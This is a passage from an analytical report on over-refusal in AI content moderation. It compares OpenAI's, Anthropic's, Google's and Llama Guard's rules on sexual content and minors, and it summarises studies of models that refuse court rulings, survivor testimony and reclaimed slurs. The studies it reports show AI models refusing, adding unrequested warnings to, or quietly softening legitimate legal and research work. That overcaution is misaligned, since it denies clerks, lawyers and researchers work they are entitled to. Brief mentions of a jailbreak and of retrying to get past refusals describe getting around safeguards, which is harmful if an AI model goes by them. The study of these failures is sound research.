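All five predictions assume that rules, incentives and procedures cause a large part of the problem. Many AI errors may simply happen because the systems misunderstand text. A filter that matches words can't tell a memoir from an erotic story, whatever rule it applies. A weak model may misidentify who is speaking, miss irony or fail to account for how a chapter began. If this is the main cause, errors will become less common as models improve, and companies have little reason to rewrite their rules.

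Some of the human errors were probably failures of reading too, since the Canadian mail inspector only skimmed the books she stopped.

A model that understands texts better would help even a company with a very low threshold for blocking. If the threshold is a 0.1% chance of violating the rule, and a weak model gives every text that mentions child abuse a 1% chance, the company blocks them all. A better model might give a survivor's memoir a 0.01% chance and a story written to arouse a 60% chance, so the company could allow the memoir without raising its threshold. Over-blocking may therefore fall considerably even if the company's incentives stay the same. Merit exceptions could also begin to work at the first screening, since a model that understands a novel can apply them.

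Better reading comprehension can't fix an overbroad rule. A more capable model applying Iowa's law would still remove Angelou's memoir, and it might find passages in other books that a weaker model had missed. Better comprehension also won't settle disputes about what a rule means, such as the one over "implied to be" in Lauren Mastrosa's case.

The explanations lead to different expectations about new models. If errors come from poor reading, new models should produce fewer false positives and fewer false negatives under the same rule, with the largest gains on long, ironic or unfamiliar texts. If they come from the rule's wording, wrongful blocks should persist on the harmless texts it covers until someone narrows the rule. If wrongful blocks occur because missed violations hurt a company more, the company could reduce them by raising its threshold for blocking, but more violations would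 get through.

A fall in the error rate from one generation of models to the next would not be enough to show whether the model or the rule was responsible, because companies often change their rules and thresholds at the same time. Researchers would have to change the rule and the model one at a time.

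## What AI companies' published rules say

Researchers have to know what a company's rules allow before they can count over-refusals. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid sexual content about minors, but they word the ban differently, and the verb can determine whether a model may edit a survivor's memoir. Judges interpret a statute from the ordinary meaning of its words, its headings, its exceptions and its stated purpose. The same method works on company rules, although no court is likely to rule on the result and the drafters may not have weighed every word.

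### OpenAI's three categories of content

OpenAI updated its Model Spec twice in the second half of 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the 18 August version clarified how models should deal with teenagers and with false premises, and made "a few other small changes". The current version, dated 29 October, reorganised the guidance around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old one and found them "philosophically and practically similar". The document's red lines, which include facilitating child abuse, had not changed.

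The February 2025 version already sorted disallowed content into three categories, as Mowshowitz summarised in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The only prohibited content is sexual content involving minors, which the model may not produce even by transforming text the user supplies. Restricted content includes hazardous information and sensitive personal data, which the model may transform but not volunteer. Sensitive content, such as erotica or gore, is acceptable in some contexts. The ban on transforming sexual content about minors is probably still in place after both updates, since the August notes list no change to these categories and Mowshowitz found the October text similar.

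The ban also covers fiction, but it allows factual, non-graphic discussion of sexual abuse. It is a root rule, so neither users nor developers building on OpenAI's models can override it. A publisher building an editing tool for survivors' memoirs, for example, could not turn it off for its tool.

For other sexual material, the October 2025 version of OpenAI's rules has something close to a merit defence. It tells the model not to produce erotica or depictions of non-consensual sex except in "scientific, historical, news, artistic or other contexts where sensitive content is appropriate" (OpenAI, 2025). The model has to assess merit before it answers, so researchers can use the exception to test directly the prediction that merit makes little difference at the first screening.

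The same version lets the model translate, summarise, classify or correct text the user pastes in, even when the result would otherwise be restricted or sensitive. The model may not add disallowed material or fill in missing parts. OpenAI reasons that translating a text adds little danger when the user already has it and could translate it with other tools. That reasoning applies equally to a survivor with her own manuscript, but the transformation rule does not override the ban on sexual content about minors. OpenAI could reply that translating an illegal text creates a new copy for new readers, and that Canada and New South Wales punish text as well as pictures.

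The rules change sharply at age eighteen. If a woman's memoir describes being raped at nineteen, the model can consider the artistic context and correct the passage. If she was seventeen, the same passage may be prohibited regardless of its artistic value. Any age limit treats some similar cases differently, but this one also determines whether the model can consider artistic value at all.

OpenAI's rules on extremism and hatred depend more on how a text treats its subject. The model may quote extremist propaganda to explain it, but it may not write a recruitment pamphlet, even with a disclaimer. Hateful content about protected groups "includes slurs", but the rules allow critical, analytical and educational uses that do not endorse the hatred. None of those uses clearly covers a reclaimed slur in a gay writer's dialogue. Such dialogue arguably does not target the group and so was never hateful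 content, but the model has to infer this.

The document's examples also label some refusals as violations, such as refusing to explain sexual intercourse in biological terms or to translate a tourist's question about cannabis. These labels help anyone counting false positives, because the company itself has identified the wrong answers.

### The verbs in Anthropic's usage policy

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* governs how people use Claude, the company's model. It is stricter about adult sex than OpenAI's spec because it forbids users to "depict or request sexual intercourse or sex acts" and has no exception for art. It also forbids users to "fetishize or sexualize" minors, "including in fictional settings" or through role-play, and to "facilitate, promote, or depict incest". The policy forbids users only to "promote, trivialize, or glorify" sexual violence.

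The incest rule covers any depiction, however the passage treats it, and so resembles Iowa's ban on descriptions of sex acts. The rule on sexual violence covers only passages that glorify it, which resembles the distinction between depicting abuse and endorsing it. A chapter summary of Toni Morrison's *The Bluest Eye*, for example, could depict incest without glorifying anything. Taken literally, the policy allows a restrained account of rape by a stranger but forbids an equally restrained account of rape by a father.

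A court would probably try to avoid that result. The incest rule appears under the heading "Do Not Generate Sexually Explicit Content", which suggests that it concerns explicit scenes, and the policy's stated purpose is to prevent "real-world harm". But judges also tend to assume that drafters who wrote an exception in one place left it out elsewhere on purpose. Anthropic exempted "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction" from its ban on impersonation and gave journalism some protection in its section on surveillance, but it wrote no exception to the incest rule. Both readings are reasonable, so the rule is vague, and on the literal reading it is also overbroad.

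"Sexualize" also has two possible meanings. It could mean presenting a child as an object of sexual interest, or placing a child in any sexual context. A survivor's memoir does only the second. "Sexualize" appears next to "fetishize", and courts often interpret a word by the words around it, which favours the narrower meaning.

With that meaning, the verb "sexualise" deals quite well with the problem Canadian legislators struggled with, because a ban on sexualising children can cover stories written to arouse without covering memoirs. Someone still has to judge how a whole passage treats the child.

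Anthropic's policy defines a minor as anyone under eighteen, whatever the local law, and does not mention adults who seem younger. The main character of Lauren Mastrosa's novel, an eighteen-year-old who role-plays as a toddler, would not obviously be a minor under that definition. Anthropic's rules would still prohibit the book's sexual scenes because they also forbid content related to "sexual fetishes or fantasies".

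Anthropic tells users that being blocked "does not by itself indicate a violation" of the policy, so its automatic safeguards can stop more than its rules forbid. Security researchers and life scientists can apply for adjusted safeguards through verification programmes. The policy lists no such programme for novelists, or for lawyers and therapists who work with abuse cases. Users can report a bad answer with a feedback button or by e-mail, but the policy describes no appeal against a refusal.

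A false positive could also have consequences outside the company. Anthropic promises to report child sexual abuse material, including AI-generated material, to the authorities, but its policy doesn't specify whether prose can count. Most refusals would never lead to a report, but the omission matters for a novelist in Canada, where written fiction can be criminal.

### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

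Anthropic uses a separate document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), in training Claude. The document generally favors good judgment over strict rules, and tries to explain the reasons for the rules it does impose. It makes an exception for a short list of "hard constraints", which Claude should follow even if someone has convinced it that ethics requires otherwise. One of these forbids generating child sexual abuse material.

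This constraint is much narrower than the usage policy. It covers only what the model itself generates, while the policy also covers promoting or facilitating abuse and several kinds of adult content. Translating a court judgment or correcting a memoir would break the constraint only if the resulting text counted as abuse material. The constraint makes no exception for artistic merit. Few people would want one for material that is clearly child sexual abuse material, but the difficulty is deciding which texts qualify.

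Outside the hard constraints, Askell and Carlsmith warn against refusing whenever there is doubt. They write that the risks of an overly cautious Claude are "just as real" to Anthropic as those of a harmful one, and that failing to help usually has a downside even when it is justified. In the blocking formula, this puts the cost of a false positive well above zero. The constitution gives no ratio between that cost and the cost of a false negative, so it can't be used to work out how much doubt justifies refusing a passage about a child.

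Askell and Carlsmith also describe how a narrow rule could cause refusals it doesn't require. In their example, a model learns always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't help the person. The model may come to act as if protecting itself comes first, and carry that habit into other conversations. Similarly, a model trained to refuse sexual stories about children might begin to refuse anything that mentions child abuse. Askell and Carlsmith present this as their current understanding of training, and it would explain errors that no outsider could predict from a rule's wording.

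### Google's rule and the categories of Llama Guard

Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* contain a much shorter rule, which tells the model not to generate outputs that "exploit or sexualize children". The guidelines describe avoiding such outputs as an aspiration. The rule doesn't mention fiction. "Sexualize" can be read in the same two ways as in Anthropic's policy, and "exploit" could cover anything from blackmail to a sensational true-crime book.

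Meta publishes Llama Guard, a family of safety classifiers that developers can run alongside any model. Its third version, from 2024, assigns unsafe text to hazard categories, including violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, hate and sexual content. The child exploitation category covers text that contains, describes, enables, encourages or endorses the sexual abuse of children. The violent crimes and sex-related crimes categories cover only text that enables, encourages or endorses those crimes.

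The definition of child exploitation covers a newspaper report of a child abuse trial, although the definition of violent crimes does not cover a report of a murder trial. A classifier that applied the child exploitation definition accurately would flag every report of a child abuse trial. In practice, its training examples also affect what it flags, and it may let many of these reports through. Still, child exploitation is the clearest example in the companies' rules of a category that covers testimony as well as abuse material, and a classifier that understood the reports better would not solve that problem.

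OpenAI has published a classifier for images of child sexual abuse. Its model card (OpenAI, 2026) has separate sections on how the classifier performs for different demographic groups and on its precision in use. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is one of the most useful figures a company can publish when the base rate is low.

| Rule | Trigger | Exceptions | Fiction | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
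| OpenAI, minors | Sexual content involving minors, including transformations | Factual, non-graphic discussion of abuse | Covered | None for single refusals; general promise of review in enforcement |
| OpenAI, other sensitive content | Erotica, illegal or non-consensual sex, extreme gore | Scientific, historical, news, artistic and similar contexts; transformations of the user's text | Allowed where the artistic context makes it appropriate | Same |
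| Anthropic, minors | Fetishising or sexualising | None | Expressly covered | None named; feedback button and e-mail |
| Anthropic, incest | Facilitating, promoting or depicting | None | Not mentioned | Same |
| Anthropic, sexual violence | Promoting, trivialising or glorifying | None | Not mentioned | Same |
| Google, minors | Exploiting or sexualising | None in the rule | Not mentioned | None in the rule |
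| Llama Guard 3, child exploitation | Containing, describing, enabling, encouraging or endorsing abuse | None | Covered if it describes abuse | Depends on who runs the classifier |

OpenAI promises "clear review processes" in its *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November. The phrase concerns how the company monitors users and enforces its rules against them. A user whose single request fails can rephrase it or try another model, which is quicker than any appeal but leaves no record that the first answer was wrong.

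### Applying the rules to three requests

Suppose a user pastes in a court's ruling on child abuse and asks for a summary. OpenAI's ban clearly allows the model to report the charge, the evidence and the sentence without graphic detail. Anthropic's and Google's rules on children clearly allow this too, because such a summary doesn't sexualise or exploit anyone. Anthropic's incest rule could make the answer less clear if the defendant was the child's father. Llama Guard's definition clearly forbids the summary because it describes abuse.

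If the appeal depended on exactly what the defendant did, a lawyer needs the summary to name the act, and the model has to use judgment. A request to translate the whole ruling is harder under OpenAI's rules, because a faithful translation has to reproduce graphic findings that a summary could leave out, and the ban extends to transformations. To translate the ruling, the model would have to conclude that a judge's findings of fact are not sexual content in the relevant sense. Most people would probably agree, but the rule's wording doesn't guarantee that reading.

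The second request comes from a woman who wants help editing a memoir of the abuse she suffered at eight. Much of the book will contain nothing explicit, and the rule's wording allows the model to edit those parts. OpenAI's allowance for factual discussion covers the passages that say what happened only if they are not graphic. A cautious reading would keep the model from editing the book's central chapter, but a reading based on the rule's purpose would let it correct the grammar, because the passage isn't written to arouse anyone and the author already has the text.

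Under Anthropic's policy, whether the same edit is allowed depends first on what "sexualize" means and then on who the abuser was. The broad ban on depicting sex acts could also apply. The policy's purpose supports allowing the edit, but the model needs judgment to conclude that. Applying Llama Guard's definition again requires no judgment, because the passage describes abuse.

The kind of edit she requests also matters. Correcting tenses adds nothing to the account, but making the scene more vivid would require the model to write new details about the abuse of a child. OpenAI's transformation rule makes this distinction for other sensitive material, and it would be sensible for memoirs too. A model could fix the passage's prose and leave any new description to the author.

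The third user wants to discuss a dark retelling of a fairy tale, such as Yvan Godbout's *Hansel et Gretel*. All three companies' rules allow a conversation about its themes, its narrator or its prosecution, since none of these requires sexual content. Even Llama Guard's definition might not apply if the answer mentions abuse without describing it. If the user then asks for a missing chapter, the fictional setting does not exempt it from OpenAI's or Anthropic's rules. A chapter that shows the children's fear after an assault, without sexual detail, should still be allowed. OpenAI's ban covers a chapter with sexual detail even if its tone is horrified, but under Anthropic's policy one could dispute whether such a chapter sexualises the children.

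The October update of the Model Spec might help with requests like these. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how the model should use earlier conversation and other context to judge what a person intends. A model that has edited the other chapters of a memoir has much better evidence about the author than one that sees a single page. But context can't override a root rule. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach the model little about difficult cases.

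### The case for a rule without exceptions

Someone who wants sexual material about children can ask for it as a novel, a film script or a game between invented characters, so anyone could use an exception for fiction by presenting the request that way. OpenAI applies the same reasoning in another part of its spec, where it tells the model not to write political persuasion tailored to a particular person, even when users say they are that person, because anyone could get around the rule by pretending.

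Repeated attempts make the problem worse. Suppose a model with a fiction exception recognises a false pretext 99% of the time. If someone tries 100 differently worded pretexts and the model's mistakes are independent, the chance that it recognises all of them is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, so the person has about a 63% chance of getting the material at least once. Customs officers rarely have to examine the same parcel repeatedly under different disguises.

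Askell and Carlsmith think clear rules make most sense when errors would do great harm, when the model's judgment may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage people to manipulate the model. A request for sexual material about a child can meet all three conditions. A firm rule also makes violations easier for the company to check and lets the model refuse without first winning an argument with a persistent user. These are good reasons not to make a general exception for fiction.

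They are weaker reasons for refusing to work on a survivor's manuscript. The model can judge the passage itself, even if the user is lying about having written it. If the text presents the child as a sexual object, the model should refuse even if the user claims to be a survivor. If it doesn't, correcting the grammar does little harm even when the claim is false. The pretext argument is stronger when the user asks the model to invent the scene.

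A rule without exceptions still has a scope, and users can argue about that too. Someone who can't claim an exception for art may claim that a scene is not really sexual. This leaves less room for argument than a merit defence, which invites debate about the value of the whole project. But whoever applies the rule still has to use judgment.

A rule without exceptions also does the most harm when its trigger is broad, as in Iowa's library law. A ban on sexualising children, in the narrower sense, could be just as absolute without covering survivors' memoirs. Companies could therefore keep the rule absolute, define its trigger by how the text treats the child, and publish examples, including a court ruling and a memoir.

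### How well models follow the published rules

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec a "formal framework for model behavior", but the Spec's October 2025 version says that OpenAI's models "do not yet fully reflect" it. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge something similar about Claude and its constitution.

*SpecEval* (2025) describes its study as the first systematic audit of whether models follow their own providers' published specifications. For each statement in a specification, the researchers had one AI model generate test prompts, then measured how well the tested model's answers followed the statement. This method can cover a long document with little effort, and it judges each company's models by the company's own published rules rather than the researchers' preferences.

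It also has weaknesses that matter for sexual content. A TestMaker may refuse to write realistic prompts about abuse, or may write only obvious ones. Any automatic judge can misapply the rule in the same way as the tested model. If both classify a memoir as sexual content, the judge will mark the model's refusal as correct.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's own set of tests as a way to measure how well models follow the spec. A company that tests its own rules knows things outsiders don't, but it also chooses which cases to include. For the ban on sexual content about minors, that choice can determine the result. If every test prompt asks for forbidden material, a model that refuses all mention of child abuse gets a perfect score.

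An audit can detect this only if it pairs each forbidden request with a permitted one on the same subject, such as a request for a sexual story about a child with a request to summarise a child abuser's trial. It should also report the error rates for forbidden and permitted requests separately. A model that refuses 100 of 100 forbidden requests and 40 of 100 permitted ones averages 80% correct, as does a model that gets 80 of each right. The first model wrongly refuses permitted requests from lawyers and survivors more often, while the second would produce the forbidden material for one in five forbidden requests.

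## Tests on court rulings and victims' testimony

Staff at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court use language models on the court's own computers to draft translations and summarise short passages. Criminal rulings can describe rape and child abuse in detail, and the models sometimes refuse to process them or add a warning that nobody requested. Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, one of whom works at the court, turned such rulings into a test called TF-RefusalBench in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026).

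A refusal in this test is a false positive by almost any standard, because the court has already published the rulings with the names removed, the user supplies the text, and staff have to read it for their work.

### From 15,000 rulings to 5,200 prompts

The researchers began with more than 15,000 documents that the court's criminal division had issued since 2000. They kept long paragraphs containing at least one word from a list of obscene, sexual and violent terms, which left 648 extracts. Three AI models then compared the extracts in pairs, judging which described more severe harm. A statistical model turned these comparisons into a ranking, and the researchers kept the top 100. Of these, 89% concerned sexual content or minors, and the rest physical violence.

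When a test is built from texts that some model has already refused, its results depend on which model refused them. Choosing texts by severity reduces this dependence but doesn't eliminate it, since the researchers stopped at 100 partly because refusals and warnings became rare further down the ranking. The results therefore describe the hardest passages in the court's files, and Wuhrmann and colleagues warn against treating them as failure rates in the court's daily work.

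Of the 100 extracts, 71 were originally in German and 29 in French. The researchers used Grok 4.3, which has weak safeguards, to translate them so that all 100 existed in German, French, Italian and English. Most mainstream models refused to translate some of the extracts. For each version, the researchers wrote six translation prompts and seven summary prompts, which differed in the language of the instruction and of the requested answer, for a total of 5,200 prompts (100 × 4 × 13). Each tested model answered every prompt three times.

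Three other AI models labeled the answers by majority vote. Their labels agreed almost perfectly on refusals and fairly well on warnings. The researchers did not check these labels against those of human experts.

### Refusals and added warnings

The five tested models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values adjusted during training.

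| Model | Refusals, summaries | Refusals, translations | Warnings, summaries | Warnings, translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 7.2% | 6.4% | 3.7% | 9.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (OpenAI) | 14.7% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Apertus 70B (Swiss) | 0.0% | 0.2% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3 32B (Alibaba) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.2% | 26.5% |

Gemma refused almost as rarely as Qwen, but it attached a warning to more than a quarter of its translations, which a count of refusals alone would miss. A warning does less harm than a refusal, but it adds words the court did not write to a legal document. Gemma introduced one passage as describing a "horrific act". Wuhrmann and colleagues argue that court staff could see such comments as an attempt to influence how they judge a case.

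The wording of OpenAI's published rules does not explain GPT-OSS's results well. The rules allow a non-graphic summary of a ruling but do not make clear whether a full translation is allowed, so an outsider who had read only them would expect the model to refuse translations more often. GPT-OSS instead refused summaries about twice as often as translations. OpenAI may have trained this model on instructions that differ from its Model Spec.

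Qwen's perfect score of zero is hard to interpret because the test contains no forbidden requests, so a model that never refused anything would get the same score. The test also has no equally explicit texts about subjects other than crime, so it can't be used to check the prediction that models treat reports of abuse worse than other explicit material.

Softening is harder to notice than a refusal or a warning, so a clerk who receives a softened summary may not know to read the original, as they would after a refusal. In a side analysis, an AI judge marked 12.3% of Llama's summaries as softening or omitting explicit details beyond what a summary normally leaves out. This figure is uncertain because the three judges often disagreed about softening, and the researchers left it out of their main results. But when they read some of the summaries themselves, they found that Llama had sometimes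 dropped crucial details of the offence.

### The effects of language and chance

The language of the answer made a large difference, but the effect varied by model. Llama refused 13.6% of requests to translate into French and 1.9% of those into German. Gemma added warnings to 41.2% of its translations into English and 20% to 23% of those into the other three languages. GPT-OSS refused least often in English and most often in Italian. Wuhrmann and colleagues think developers apply safety training unevenly across languages. The machine translations could also have made some passages sound harsher or milder than the originals, which would affect these comparisons.

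Their comparison of instruction languages avoids that problem because the passage stays the same. For example, if a clerk wanted a German ruling translated into French, Llama and GPT-OSS were both more likely to refuse when the request was in German, the language of the ruling, than when it was in French. The odds of refusal were about 1.6 times as high for Llama and 2.6 times as high for GPT-OSS. The language of the instruction doesn't change the harm of the request, so no sensible rule could justify the difference.

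The same request could also succeed once and fail the next time. Of all model and prompt combinations, 81.1% produced no refusal or warning in three attempts, and 6.0% produced one every time. The remaining 12.9% gave mixed results. The researchers attribute 27% of the total variation to chance.

These shares imply that a first attempt had about a 12% chance of producing a refusal or warning, and that about half of the users affected would get an answer with neither within two more tries. Because responses vary between attempts, retrying helps a clerk as well as someone trying to get around a rule. It also means that people who test models by trying each prompt only once can misjudge the requests that sometimes succeed.

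### What happens when a prompt names the court

A human assistant would have less reason to hesitate over a document if they knew it came from a court. Wuhrmann and colleagues tested whether giving Llama 3.3 70B this information had a similar effect. They added one sentence to the system prompt, the operator's instructions that the model receives before the user's request, saying that the model was an assistant at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. This halved the refusal rate and also reduced warnings.

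A longer system prompt described the court's work, explained that some documents contain disturbing material, and told the model to reproduce it without refusing or adding warnings. It mainly reduced warnings and had only a moderate effect on refusals. So explicit permission prevented fewer refusals than simply stating where the model was working. The longer prompt may have drawn attention to subjects Llama had learned to avoid, but the experiment didn't test this.

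The researchers tried each system prompt once on 500 requests, half of them chosen because Llama had previously refused them or added a warning. Since refusals are partly random, some of those requests would have succeeded on a second attempt even without a system prompt. If the comparison figure came from the original attempts rather than a fresh run without one, part of the improvement is due to chance. The researchers call for a larger analysis.

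A second study, which shares an author, Andrei Kucharavy, with the first, found nearly the opposite. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with about eight billion parameters or fewer, small enough for a lawyer to run on an office computer to keep files confidential. The researchers split the facts sections of 200 criminal judgments from the same Swiss court into 1,652 paragraphs. They asked each model to extract the key information, with and without an opening statement that the user was legal counsel at a national supreme court.

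Llama 3.1 8B refused 19.0% of the requests without that statement and 40.3% with it. The effect was uneven across languages.

| Model | German, without → with the statement | French | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.6% → 28.5% | 12.5% → 23.4% | 18.8% → 69.0% |
| Apertus 8B | 0.8% → 2.5% | 1.1% → 19.3% | 1.4% → 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.1% → 0.1% | 0.4% → 0.1% | 0.5% → 0.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.1% → 0.4% | 0.0% → 0.1% | 0.2% → 0.2% |

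Gemma and Qwen barely refused anything. About four fifths of Llama's overall increase came from the English texts, and Apertus showed a large increase only in French. These results therefore don't show that mentioning a court makes language models in general refuse more rulings.

Even without the statement, Llama 3.1 8B refused almost a fifth of the passages, although Kucherenko and colleagues searched for judgments about particular offences and did not select the worst passages. The larger Llama 3.3 refused about 7% of a set chosen for its severity. The studies also detected refusals differently. Wuhrmann and colleagues told their judges not to count answers that only complained that a text was too short or badly formed. Kucherenko and colleagues combined an AI judge with a keyword search and describe no such exclusion, so some of the refusals they counted may be such complaints.

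They ran a second experiment with 1,000 harmless questions that sound dangerous, 200 on each of five subjects, from OR-Bench, a collection built to provoke unnecessary refusals. The supreme-court statement raised refusals in English from 7.3% to 13.2% for Llama, from 10.7% to 21.8% for Gemma and from 5.6% to 12.2% for Apertus. Claiming to be a defence lawyer also raised refusals, while Qwen's refusal rate changed little. An earlier version of the study, *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026), reported the largest relative effects on sexual subjects. Apertus refused 4 of 200 sexual questions without a statement and 34 when the user claimed to be a lawyer.

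For comparison, the researchers tried a jailbreak (an instruction meant to make a model ignore its rules) that told the models the usual restrictions did not apply. Gemma and Apertus refused less often after the jailbreak than after the polite claim to work for a supreme court, but Llama refused far more often.

Kucherenko and colleagues conclude that the claim of authority, not its exact phrasing, causes the extra refusals. When they reworded the statements and repeated the test on the sexual questions, refusals rose again. But they did not try an equally long statement about an irrelevant occupation, such as "I am a gardener working for a national park", so some models may simply refuse more often when users begin by explaining who they are.

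### Why the two studies disagree about stating a role

The first study put the court's name in the system prompt, and the second put it in a claim by the user. Developers commonly train models to give the system prompt more authority, because it comes from whoever set up the service, whereas any user can claim to be a lawyer. The wording also described the model's job in the first study and the user's job in the second.

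A suspicious model could even have a rational reason to refuse more often after such a claim. Suppose that 1% of requests on a subject are malicious, and that 10% of malicious users but only 2% of honest ones say they are lawyers. Among the users who say so, the malicious share is then

(0.01 × 0.10) / (0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 4.8%

The claim makes the request almost five times as suspicious, which could push it over a low threshold for blocking. These numbers are invented, and in a court or law firm almost every such claim would be true. The reasoning also applies poorly to extracting facts from a ruling, because the user already has the text and gains little by lying. But a model that learned to distrust claimed professions because they were used in attempts to trick it might distrust them here too.

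The models and texts also differ. Wuhrmann and colleagues tried system prompts only on a 70-billion-parameter Llama and deliberately included many requests it had refused before, which left a lot of room for improvement. Kucherenko and colleagues used an older, much smaller Llama on paragraphs it mostly accepted, which left more room for results to get worse. To find out which difference matters, researchers could give one model the same paragraphs with the court named in the system prompt, in the user's message, in both or in neither.

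Until someone does this, the two studies support only cautious advice. An institution that runs its own model should probably identify itself briefly in the system prompt and test the result in each language it uses. A lawyer using a small model may do better to leave out the introduction. Explicit statements of authorisation also increased refusals in cybersecurity work by Campbell and colleagues, which Kucherenko and colleagues cite.

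### Interviews with survivors of gun violence

Researchers who study victims' own accounts often have hundreds of pages to sort. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues at the University of Maryland tested whether small models could help. They used interviews with 21 Black men whom a hospital in the Washington, DC, area had treated for violent injuries between 2013 and 2015. The transcripts averaged about 11,500 words.

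The researchers gave Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B the interviews, usually in paragraph-length excerpts, and asked them to list the themes. In most versions of the prompt, they told the model that it was an anthropologist studying the experiences of gun violence survivors. The models still refused 44% of requests on average, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Refusals excluded up to 65% of what some of the men had said about their experiences.

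The most common reason given in the refusal messages was the men's descriptions of being shot or attacked, which the models often labeled too graphic. In some messages, the model refused to discuss content that "promotes or glorifies violence", although the men were describing violence they had suffered. In others, it declined "to sexualize or objectify survivors of firearm violence". Sexual activity and race, both central to the original study, also led to many refusals. Slang and explicit language led to refusals too, and the n-word almost always did, even where the speaker did not use it as an insult.

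The wording of these messages resembles that of companies' rules, which forbid glorifying or sexualising. The models applied those words to texts that did neither. A narrower rule would not prevent such mistakes, because the models misread the passages. In this respect, the interviews support the rival explanation that many errors come from poor reading.

The reasons stated in a refusal may not be what caused it. Zhu and colleagues sorted the messages by keyword, so a refusal containing the word "men" counted as concerning gender. Changing individual words in a passage to see which ones led to the refusal would better separate the effect of slang from that of the violence itself, but they did not do this.

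*Behavioral Coherence* (2025) reports a milder version of the same problem with Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers told the model to answer a survey about abortion as a series of imaginary women, choosing from fixed options. In each run, it refused for 52 to 64 of the 627 women (8% to 10%). The reasons given included that the options stigmatised people who had had abortions and that the request involved a minor. The model refused for 75.0% of women in the racial category "Other" and 8.1% of white women. With so few refusals in total, the "Other" group must have been small, so the exact percentage is less reliable than the existence of a gap. As in the interviews, some refusals were presented as protecting the people whose views they left out.

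Zhu and colleagues call the loss of the men's accounts "narrative erasure". But in their study, the best runs of both models found matches for all 11 themes that human researchers had identified, and runs with more refusals did not capture fewer themes on average. Common subjects such as masculinity and neighbourhood violence came up often enough to be captured despite the refusals. A theme that only one or two men mentioned would be much easier to lose, as would the details of any one man's experience. Those losses can matter in a study meant to record what individuals went through, even if the list of main themes is complete.

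The study also covers gun violence rather than sexual abuse, so its 44% refusal rate can't be used as an estimate for memoirs of child abuse. A model could refuse those memoirs more often, because companies treat the subject as more dangerous, or less often, if they contained less slang. The study does show that small models can refuse testimony at very high rates.

### Refusal rates in Anthropic's system cards

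All the tested models were small or medium-sized open models, and some were old by 2026. Anthropic publishes refusal rates for its much more capable Claude models in its system cards, the reports on tests and safeguards that accompany a release. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, gives the share of harmless requests on sensitive subjects that each of five models refused. The requests covered 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic ran the tests through its developer API without a system prompt, and again with the system prompt of its consumer site, claude.ai.

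| Model | All areas, API | All areas, claude.ai | Child safety, API | Child safety, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 0% | 0.17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 0.15% | 0.19% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 0.63% | 1.35% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 0% | 0.45% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.03% | not offered | 0% | not offered |

When Anthropic released Opus 5 in July, it described the model's over-refusal rate as among the lowest of any recent model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the newer model also rarely refused harmless requests.

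These rates are far below those in the studies of courts and survivors, as expected if better models read sensitive texts better. But the requests were different, so the gap doesn't measure the improvement. A harmless request about child safety could be a parent's question about the warning signs of abuse, which is much easier to handle than a request to translate a judge's graphic findings. Anthropic chose the requests itself, and its description of them mentions neither court rulings nor survivors' manuscripts. Running TF-RefusalBench on the Claude models would give a direct comparison.

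With the claude.ai system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave fewer harmful answers but refused more harmless requests. By Anthropic's deliberately strict grading, it answered 0.47% of harmful requests in a harmful way, down from 5.33% without the prompt. Refusals of harmless requests rose from zero to 0.34%. The reduction in harmful answers was smaller in child safety, because the model already handled 99.90% of harmful requests in that area safely without the prompt.

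Stating a professional reason made the small Llama refuse legitimate work, but it sometimes led Anthropic's far more capable model to help more than Anthropic wanted. In some longer conversations about child safety, the underlying model accepted an academic or protective reason for the questions and gave specific information about grooming tactics. Anthropic considered the risk low because literature on protecting children contains the same details. The claude.ai system prompt greatly reduced the behaviour.

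The card's refusal rates cover the model and its system prompt, but not the additional safeguards that Anthropic applies in production. Anthropic does discuss those safeguards for cybersecurity, and it acknowledges that its classifiers will keep blocking some harmless uses because it has chosen "a wider safety margin" while it improves them. The card gives no comparable account of classifiers for child safety. A survivor editing a memoir on the live service could therefore be blocked by a safeguard that the refusal rates don't cover.

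## Tests on minority speech

In the interviews with survivors of gun violence, small models almost always refused passages containing the n-word. Reclaimed slurs are hard for any filter because the same word can be affectionate or hateful, depending on who says it to whom. They are a direct test of the prediction that screening by vocabulary wrongly blocks more minority speech.

### Nine systems and 300 posts

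Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, audited how nine systems handle three slurs: the n-word, the b-word and the f-word (the slur for gay men). They used 300 English-language posts, 100 for each slur, which members of the targeted groups had labelled. About 59% of the posts counted as reclaimed uses and the rest as derogatory.

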